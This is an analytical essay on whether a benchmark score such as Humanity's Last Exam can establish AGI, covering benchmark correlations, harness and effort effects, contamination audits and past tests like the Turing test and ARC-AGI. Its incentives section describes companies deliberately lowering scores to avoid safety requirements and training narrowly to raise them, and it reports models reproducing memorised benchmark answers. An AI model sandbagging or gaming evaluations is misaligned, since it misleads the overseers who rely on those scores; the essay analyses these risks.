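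Some analyses find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis that separated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, although the three still correlated with each other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second dimension beyond the general one and names it after Anthropic's Claude models. Still, a project manager choosing between two models by HLE score alone should probably pick the one with the higher score.

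Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models released years apart. Epoch AI itself cautions that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more schooling. Within one school class, the connection mostly disappears. Krakauer tried to reduce the effect of time by splitting the models into periods. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the following months, and 64% from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. He suggests that search (working through hard problems) and recall were becoming less closely linked.

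The 64% rests on only four models, so Krakauer rightly calls the result provisional. With so few, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. The 92% comes from eight models of roughly the same age, which suggests that time doesn't explain everything. The 79.4% in *One Capability or Many?* also comes from a snapshot of frontier models. The common factor is probably real, but what it consists of is less clear. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models in 2024, found a factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation, and concluded that it was better described as achievement than as intelligence. It resembled crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge), and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence (the ability to handle unfamiliar problems). This distinction is close to Chollet's.

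A more basic problem with using the common factor to declare AGI is that correlations show how models compare with one another but don't measure how good any of them is. Suppose three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on an expert exam, and 4%, 8% and 12% on a set of professional tasks. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but the best model still fails 88% of the professional tasks. The analysis also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks, because if all models score zero on it, their scores don't vary and it contributes nothing to the factor.

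Chaining correlations together is also risky. Reynolds writes of evidence in general that "warranted links don't automatically make a warranted chain." Suppose HLE correlates at 0.7 with a general factor, and the factor correlates at 0.7 with success at some job. HLE and success at the job could still have no positive correlation, because each can overlap with a different part of the factor. That would be an unlucky case, but only a direct comparison can rule it out.

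Reynolds gives the example of a law firm that relies on a good benchmark score. The benchmark tested a base model, but the firm uses a product that adds search tools to the model, and its lawyers review the results. The firm cares about the errors that still reach clients. Careful studies of each stage may exist, but they used different conditions and different kinds of request, so their results can't simply be combined. Reynolds also mentions legal-research companies that advertised that their tools' design prevented made-up citations and claims. A later evaluation found such errors in more than 17% of queries.

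### Ten abilities in place of one exam

If one exam can't establish generality, testers could measure many abilities separately. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks is the researcher Fortune quoted on the 50% mark, and co-author Long Phan is first author of the HLE preprint. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It scores ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on human mental tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

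| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
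| Long-term memory storage | Retaining newly learned information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Seeing, reasoning about and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

HLE mostly tests general knowledge and mathematics, the first and third rows of the table, with some reasoning and some images. Full marks for those two abilities would give a system 20 out of 100. HLE's questions are also harder than the knowledge questions in the ten-ability framework, one of which is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-5 already had nearly full marks for general knowledge in the framework when it scored 25.3% on HLE. Its zero for memory storage would trouble an employer more than its HLE score,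 because someone who forgot every correction by the next morning would be hard to employ, however much they knew.

Researchers use the term jagged ability when a system does some very hard tasks well but fails some easy ones. A total score can hide those failures. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. If a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, its arithmetic mean is 810 / 10 = 81, which looks like a good grade. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one of the scores is 0.

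The objection doesn't affect the definition itself, because an average of 100 requires a score of 100 on every ability. It does apply when someone uses the average to measure progress or sets a lower pass mark. With a pass mark of 90, a system could score 100 on nine abilities, be unable to remember anything new, and still count as AGI.

Fourati looks for a middle course between the two averages. He uses a family of averages, where *s* stands for the scores, *n* for how many there are and *p* for a number that sets how strict the average is:

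average(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1. On this coherence-based measure, GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24. The system with nine scores of 90 and one of 0 scores about 34. Its average is about 67 for *p* between 0 and 1, and about 2 for *p* between −1 and 0.

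These figures depend on how one treats zeros. The formula is undefined for a score of zero when *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive floor. He reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, which is consistent with a floor of about one millionth of full marks. In the example, that floor gives a geometric mean of 23 instead of 0, and a floor of 1% gives 57. The choice of floor therefore changes the result by more than 30 points, yet it is somewhat arbitrary, because few tests of an ability could distinguish a millionth of full marks from 1%. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small improvements from zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose only change is that memory storage rises from 0 to 30. Its arithmetic mean rises by three points, while its geometric mean rises from 16 to roughly 55.

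Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24 is closer to its 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than its arithmetic mean is. This is weak evidence, since percentages on unrelated scales can agree by accident. His claim that a system with no ability in some essential area can't be general also doesn't hold for people. A deaf person might score zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Whether a gap matters depends on whether the system can work around it, which neither average measures. GPT-5's lack of lasting memory looks more serious than deafness because nearly every job requires learning as you work, but this is a judgement about work and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

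### Getting an easy question right every time

Ability can also be jagged within one simple skill. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts. Google DeepMind released the benchmark on 24 November 2026. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

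The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variations. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, or sixteen correct answers in all. HLE has no such requirement. A model normally gets one attempt at each question, and a correct answer counts even if the model would have failed on a second attempt.

If a model is right 98% of the time and its failures are independent of one another, its chance of sixteen successes in a row is 0.98 to the 16th power, or about 72%. The top five models did better than independent failures would predict. They answered between 96% and 98% of single attempts correctly, which would give between 52% and 72% for sixteen in a row, but they averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best model, OpenAI's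 GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts. With independent failures, it would have gotten all sixteen right in 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%.

The difference arises because the failures cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2% of attempts, and all the failures fell within about ten of the 136 families (7.6%). Within those families it must have failed roughly 29% of the time, or between four and five answers out of sixteen. It is therefore almost always right on most kinds of easy task but quite unreliable on a few. Most of the errors concern images. Faisal reports that mistakes about positions, directions and paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%.

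This is good news only for someone who can find out where the weak spots are. A company that tested a model on a hundred routine tasks might miss a weak family of tasks, then encounter it every day in one part of the business. Other leading models are much less consistent than GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 73.7% of families, and the weakest of the 18 models completed 18.6%.

The results need the same caution as HLE's early scores. A prompt could seed a family only if at least one of five existing models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The benchmark therefore consists of easy questions that are hard for models, and models would fail less often on the easy questions of an ordinary day. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also notes significant progress by leading models over the previous six months, so these particular weaknesses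 may not last.

People also make mistakes on these tasks. According to Faisal, the human raters who checked the original questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores. If people's errors were independent, they would get sixteen in a row right only 21% of the time, although human errors probably cluster too. Humanity's First Exam therefore doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models, but it does show that a model can solve problems few specialists could solve and still repeatedly misread a neon sign. Hardly anyone who could answer HLE's questions would keep misreading the sign, so a high exam score is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a model.

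### Long professional tasks

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) criticise exams such as HLE for testing what a model knows rather than what it can do. They built a benchmark of 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing to law, based on projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. An AI agent gets a virtual computer with the software that people in the field use, and has to deliver a finished file. One suitable task is to move a running cheetah into a video of a different race, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out frame by frame and matching the colours.

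The best combination in the June 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's Codex agent, fully completed 24.0% of the tasks. It completed none of the 38 hardest tasks, and no other combination completed more than one. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 64.7% on the easiest group. The same agent had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known benchmark of work at a computer's command line, but it scored only 23.3% on the most similar part of Agents' Last Exam. So a high score on one practical benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score on another, even when both involve similar work.

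Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of one agent's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attributed the main difficulty to missing domain knowledge. Agents without it often wrote a quick script instead of using the program a professional would use. This complicates the contrast between knowing and doing, because the agents did lack knowledge. But it was practical knowledge that people pick up at work, and HLE's questions, which have short, checkable answers, can hardly test it.

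Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) also test long tasks in *GDPx*, from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries. They chose eleven areas where they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored exactly 0 on finance and law. Different models led in other areas. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in chip design and quantitative trading, GPT-6 Astra in materials science and AI research, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and, narrowly, software engineering.

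Such low scores are partly deliberate. Like HLE's makers, Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that current models would usually fail, so 12% isn't an estimate of how much of the work in these fields AI can do. They also left out whole industries, including government, real estate and insurance, because they wanted to follow the most valuable uses. GDPx therefore tests frontier work but is a poor measure of generality.

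These benchmarks agree with HLE at the very top, but their rankings differ further down. Kan and colleagues call Claude Opus 5.5 the best all-round model, and it also has the highest HLE score in Artificial Analysis's results. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Scale AI's HLE results in May 2026, but when Sun and colleagues ran 14 models with the same agent software, Gemini tied for fourth place with 14.1%, while GPT-5.5 led with 21.1%. Claude Fable 5.1, in one of its settings, has the third-highest HLE score in Artificial Analysis's list, 58.7%. In a November 2026 ranking on professional tasks, Artificial Analysis placed that model, in the same setting, thirteenth, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

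These comparisons are inexact. The HLE lists don't always cover the same models as the professional benchmarks, some of the models that ranked above Fable 5.1 in November were newer, and the margins of error around thirteenth place overlap. Overall, the results fit the common factor, and HLE is a fair guide to which models are strong but a poor one to the order among close competitors. *One Capability or Many?* points to a similar problem in its full title, which says that two ways of testing validity "disagree about economic benchmarks". One tests how scores correlate with each other, and the other tests what they predict.

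In deciding whether AGI has arrived, how well a model performs matters more than how it ranks against other models. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61.4% on the expert questions in HLE, but no model, including Opus 5.5, scored above 12% on GDPx. Someone who knew only the HLE score could not predict the GDPx score.

### Passing without being general, and failing despite being general

A rule that treats passing HLE as proof of AGI can therefore accept a system that isn't general or miss one that is.

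Current models are already close to the first error, in which a system passes the exam without having general ability. Their HLE scores are rising quickly, but the exam does not require them to retain what they learn, finish a two-week project or read a sign correctly every time. Developers may improve all of these abilities along with the HLE score, and the common factor gives some reason to expect that they will. But if memory or reliability lags behind, the exam will not show it, and a system could pass with the same gap that GPT-5 had.

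The second error, in which an AGI fails the exam, is possible under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, although defenders of the rule hold that passing is necessary for AGI. A well-educated adult knows nothing about hummingbird tendons or the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew and would score close to zero on HLE. An AI with the same abilities as that adult would meet their definition of AGI but fail the exam. Definitions based on outperforming people at most paid work require more expertise, but not a specialist's knowledge of a hundred academic fields in one system.

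The defender's best answer is that developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, so the models tend to gain knowledge before other abilities. GPT-5 scored 9 points out of 10 for general knowledge but none for memory storage. If AGI comes from the same methods, it will probably know enough to pass HLE long before it is general. This is a reasonable expectation for current methods, but it wouldn't hold for a smaller system that relied on looking facts up and took the exam without a search engine. A capable system can also lose marks for reasons unrelated to ability. Kan and colleagues found that safety filters, which block answers on sensitive subjects, had lowered the GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

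Changing the pass mark wouldn't make the exam a reliable test of general ability. Raising it from 60% to 80% would delay a pass by a system that isn't general, but the exam still wouldn't test memory, reliability or long projects. A general system without specialist knowledge would be even further from passing.

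## What changes a score without changing the ability

If Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were the accepted test for AGI, with a pass mark of 65%, Claude Opus 5.5 would fail the original exam, where Artificial Analysis measured its score at 61.4% using only the questions without images. It would pass HLE-Diamond, the refined edition of 1,000 questions, where Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 68%. That score also depends on the mix of questions. The model answered 78% of the reasoning questions and 58% of the knowledge questions correctly, so it would have scored about 72% on an edition with 70% reasoning questions.

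A threshold needs a single score, but the same model can get several, and not only because of the questions. The software around the model, the tools and computing time it gets, the number of attempts it is allowed and any earlier exposure to the questions can each change its score by more than the few points that separate a pass from a fail.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so what it can remember depends largely on what the harness sends back to it.

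The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score reflects how many actions a player needs compared with people who completed the same levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

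With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
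|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, max, the harness accounts for 36 points. The harness makes an even larger difference at lower settings. With no reasoning effort, the model scores 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than its best result in the Standard harness. It should have little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the gain probably comes mostly from keeping a better record of the game.

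One can treat the 99.9% as an artefact. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for comparisons because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The harness provides all the information a player needs, but the model has to choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. On this view, choosing what to remember is part of the ability being tested, and software that does it for the model inflates the score.

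OpenAI argues the opposite in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published about a month before Astra's release. Its engineers investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When the engineers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses these settings in ChatGPT and its Codex agent, so it considers the higher score closer to what customers get.

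OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs confirmed that the effect is large. The Provider Adapter also gives the model no information about the games. It lets the model keep its own reasoning, as the people who set the human baseline could keep theirs. The higher score is therefore the better guide to what the system will do in use. The lower score is still useful because it shows how much the model depends on the memory its maker built for it, and a job that lasts months may strain that memory more than a puzzle game does.

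Comparing scores from different harnesses is harder to defend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that sentence. Many outlets then compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The improvement is still very large, but 37 points of the reported gain came from changing the harness.

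A rule can't correct for the harness by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the effect varies. The better harness added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games and between 36 and 80 points to Astra's on the Semi-Private set, depending on the effort setting.

### Tools and computing effort

Tools such as web search and a code interpreter can raise an HLE score by letting a model look up an obscure fact or run a long calculation, as a human expert would. With web search, a model can also look for the question itself. HLE's public questions are on the internet, and a model that finds the answer key has shown only that it can search. HLE's check for searchable answers dates from early 2025, before people had spent many months discussing the exam.

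Outsiders can check whether a model looked up the answers if they keep a record of what it did. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, a program scans each attempt and gives a zero to any it flags for looking up the solution, according to the published methods of Artificial Analysis. The same company runs HLE-Diamond without tools, so the model can't look up answers, but few people use models that way.

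ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. That is fair when comparing the model with those players, but an employer would presumably let both people and the model use a computer.

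Computing effort changes scores even when the tools stay the same. Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks, including HLE-Diamond, into an Intelligence Index. On version 5 of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting, where the average task costs $0.98, and 58 at its highest, where it costs $10.04. Opus 5.5 had the highest score in the October results, but at its lowest setting it falls just below Claude Haiku 5.5, which scores 36 at its highest. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score varies by 29 points between settings, and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 20.

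Developers naturally report results from the highest setting. That seems right for judging whether a capability exists anywhere, but cost also matters for judging when AI will affect ordinary work. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at $1.27 per task, three points below Claude Opus 5.5, and costs about an eighth as much, so many firms would use it more.

A rule that limits the effort setting would not necessarily limit spending, or vice versa. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, Astra cost nearly twice as much with no reasoning effort as with the maximum, and scored 27 points lower. Presumably it wasted many requests on moves that it would have avoided with more reasoning.

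### How many attempts count

Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's benchmark of easy questions, shows how much a score depends on how successes are counted. The weakest model scores 18.6% if it must get every repeat and every variation right. Kelly and colleagues report at least 98.5% for the same model when one success in four attempts is enough. An average over single attempts lies in between. A hospital would probably want the strict count, though a developer choosing a headline figure would prefer the looser one.

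HLE's single attempt per question avoids this problem, but a developer can still rerun the whole exam until the model passes by chance, without improving it. Suppose a model always answers 850 of the 2,500 questions correctly, always fails 650, and has an even chance on each of the other 1,000. On average it gets 850 + 500 = 1,350 right, or 54%. If the pass mark is 55%, it needs 1,375, so it must get at least 525 of the 1,000 uncertain questions right. The chance of that is about 6% on a single run. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%.

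Changing the grader can also change a score a little. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade answers for its index, and scores rose slightly while the rankings hardly changed. A shift this small matters only near a pass mark, but a threshold rule would focus attention on the scores there.

### Questions the model has already met

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems that it published in 2024. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the description and the code, writes a change, and solves the problem if the change passes tests that were hidden from the model.

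OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For instance, one test required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for, and 5.1% had other faults.

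The 59.4% is the error rate only among problems OpenAI picked out as difficult for its model. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A programmer who solved all the others would score about 84%, similar to the ceiling that wrong answer keys put on HLE.

Some models nevertheless solved problems that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI counted 31 such solutions by its own GPT-5.2. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not clearly mention. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. If memory explained all 31 solutions, it would have added 6.2 points to the model's score. That is a rough upper estimate for these problems, because a model may sometimes guess what the tests require. Memory could also have helped on problems that the model might have solved anyway.

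OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem over up to 15 turns. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, and stopped reporting scores. OpenAI was auditing its competitors' models as well as its own, but it published the exchanges, and its own model was among the clearest cases of exposure. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now also rates the benchmark as flawed.

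Similar contamination is plausible for HLE. Its questions have been public since January 2025, and a short answer is easier to memorise than a code change. The audit shows that leading models memorise public tests, but it can't show how many points any model has gained on HLE.

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, released on 27 October 2026, made 60% of the index depend on private questions or held-out answers. Open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, fell further behind. The best of them had trailed the leader by 3 points in the previous version. In version 5, the gap was 12 points counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, and 26 points counting only models with released weights. Their developers may have trained towards the public tests, but the wider gap alone does not establish this.

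But the company changed the tasks at the same time, adding two benchmarks, upgrading three and removing three. The gap is also widest on two datasets that anyone can download, so secrecy can't be the cause there. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 37% on HLE-Diamond against 68% for the leader, and 34% against 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. The best open-weights model trails by 27 points on the private physics questions and by 18 on the private coding tasks. If private questions had exposed contamination, one would expect larger gaps on the private tests.

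Images may explain part of the gap, because the company's older HLE test used only text, while 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include an image. A model that cannot read images must answer those from the text alone, so it may lose up to 27 points for a reason unrelated to contamination. Removing questions that models already solve also lowers scores. For the physics questions, the company dropped the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61% on the remaining 40. If it solved all of the other 30, it would score about 78% on the full set.

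One of the changes comes closer to a fair experiment. For its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published, along with questions that had become too easy, and added or repaired others. Models then scored 2 points lower on average, with a median drop of 0.6 points. Removing easy questions should lower scores by itself, so contamination probably contributed little for the typical model, unless the repairs raised scores enough to hide it. The average drop is well above the median, which suggests that a few models lost much more than the rest. Those models may have been trained on the public questions, or more of their score may have come from the easy ones.

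Version 5 is a sensible precaution but weak evidence that contamination inflated the old scores. The SWE-bench audit is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI got the models to reproduce the answers from memory.

### When money or law depends on the score

Companies already have reasons to train for benchmarks. VentureBeat reported that in January 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped from its index three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. Anthropic and Google both cite the index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave held-out questions more weight, saying it wanted "to prevent gaming".

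Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Tying money to a declaration of AGI would give companies a much stronger reason to raise a score than marketing does. Suppose a company had a contract to receive a large payment when its model reached 65% on HLE. If the model scored 63%, the company would gain more from another two points on this exam than from a much larger improvement in memory or reliability. It could pay experts to write tens of thousands of new questions in the same style and train the model on them.

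Training a model on questions like the exam's would really make it better at them. No exam question would leak, so this would not be cheating in the usual sense, but the score would become a weaker guide to the model's other abilities. Researchers found that benchmark scores rise together among models whose developers were trying to improve many abilities at once. That pattern may not hold if one exam becomes worth far more than the others.

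Companies can also have an incentive to score low. If passing triggered costly safety requirements, a company might prefer to score 64%. It could do so without sabotaging the model, either by submitting it at a low effort setting, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score on the Artificial Analysis index by 23 points, or by asking for a harness with little memory. If passing brought both rewards and burdens, it would be hard even to guess which way a score was biased.

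Private questions prevent a model from passing by reciting answers, but the developer can still train it on similar questions. The questions also may not stay private. When an outsider tests a model that runs only on the developer's computers, the questions pass through those computers. The tester then has to either trust the developer not to keep them or write new questions for the next test, which creates a new edition of the exam.

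Outside testing fixes a different set of problems, because an independent tester can choose the settings before seeing any results, run the exam a fixed number of times and publish all the scores. ARC Prize now lists results from both harnesses with clear labels, which should make mistaken comparisons rarer. But independent testers also differ. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and it substantially changed its harness in February 2026. Independent testers also can't decide whether a model should get its usual memory, because that depends on what the rule is for.

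### What a rule would have to fix in advance

Artificial Analysis already specifies much of this for HLE-Diamond. It gives each model one attempt at all 1,000 questions without tools, uses the official prompts and has one named AI model mark the answers. A rule with legal or financial consequences would have to settle the following before anyone took the exam:

- the question set, including the share of each subject, whether the questions are private and how to treat models that can't read images;
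- the edition, with a date, and whether later corrections to the answer key can change an earlier result;
- the harness, in particular what the model may remember between requests;
- the tools, and who checks the records for looked-up answers;
- the budget, as a spending limit per question as well as an effort setting;
- the number of attempts, both at each question and at the whole exam, and whether the average or the best result counts;
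- the tester, who must be independent of the developer, and the person or model that marks the answers;
- the margin of error, and whether all of it has to lie above the pass mark. For a score of 68% on 1,000 questions it is about 2.9 points either way, so a model with that score would clear a pass mark of 65% only barely.

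## What happened when systems passed earlier tests of general intelligence

Even if an institution settles every item on that list, few people may accept the result. The exam rule assumes that people who disagree about AGI today will agree once a system passes. AI systems have already passed several tests that people linked to general intelligence, and none ended the argument. The best-known declarations of AGI also came from people who weren't relying on an agreed test.

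### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then says which is the person. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and offered the test as a replacement. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described it as an operational definition, under which a machine counts as intelligent if a human can't tell it from another human. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

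Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran a Turing test in 2025. Each judge, either a student or a paid online participant, chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A machine indistinguishable from a person would be chosen about 50% of the time, so the judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people.

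This was a clear pass by Turing's standard, but it "barely made the news," according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The result led nobody to announce AGI, and most people who had doubted that language models were intelligent still did.

The details of the study give the doubters some support. GPT-4.5 scored 73% when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, but 36% without that instruction. The instruction made it better at seeming human but presumably no better at anything else. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, scored 23%, slightly better than GPT-4o. If such a simple program can fool nearly a quarter of judges, a five-minute chat is a weak test of intelligence, and Turing's 30% mark was set not far above that level.

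### The ARC-AGI puzzles and FrontierMath

François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are more closely connected to AGI, including by name. In the first two, the player works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The third consists of the games without instructions described in the previous section. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, chooses tasks that ordinary people can do. At the other extreme, Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a small set of research-level mathematics problems that would take specialists a long time.

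| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Later score | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 87.5% (preview of o3) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 3% (o3) | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 83.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 97.6% |

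OpenAI published Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath in its launch announcement, along with the later scores in the bottom two rows. The 24% comes from ARC Prize (2025). Its competition that year drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, but no team won the grand prize. The 0.43% comes from the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* by ddxgz, who had expected low scores, but not that low.

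AI systems are taking less and less time to reach high scores on these tests. ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten for about five years before a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% in December 2024. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% to 95.0% in less than a year and a half. ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026, according to ARC Prize, and Astra scored 99.9% on it about five months later.

ARC Prize had warned against treating such scores as AGI. When the o3 preview did well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote that passing the benchmark did not amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can any longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize stated that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". When Astra saturated the benchmark, ARC Prize repeated that it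 was "not claiming that it is AGI". TNW reported that Mike Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

But ARC Prize was wrong to expect that efficiency would keep separating people from machines on ARC-AGI-3. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it thought that even an AI that solved the games might need many more moves than a person. For its human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer moves than this on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize called this a material milestone and said that Astra had matched and surpassed human parity on this measure. It still withheld the term AGI because the games have fixed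 rules and goals, unlike most real-world situations.

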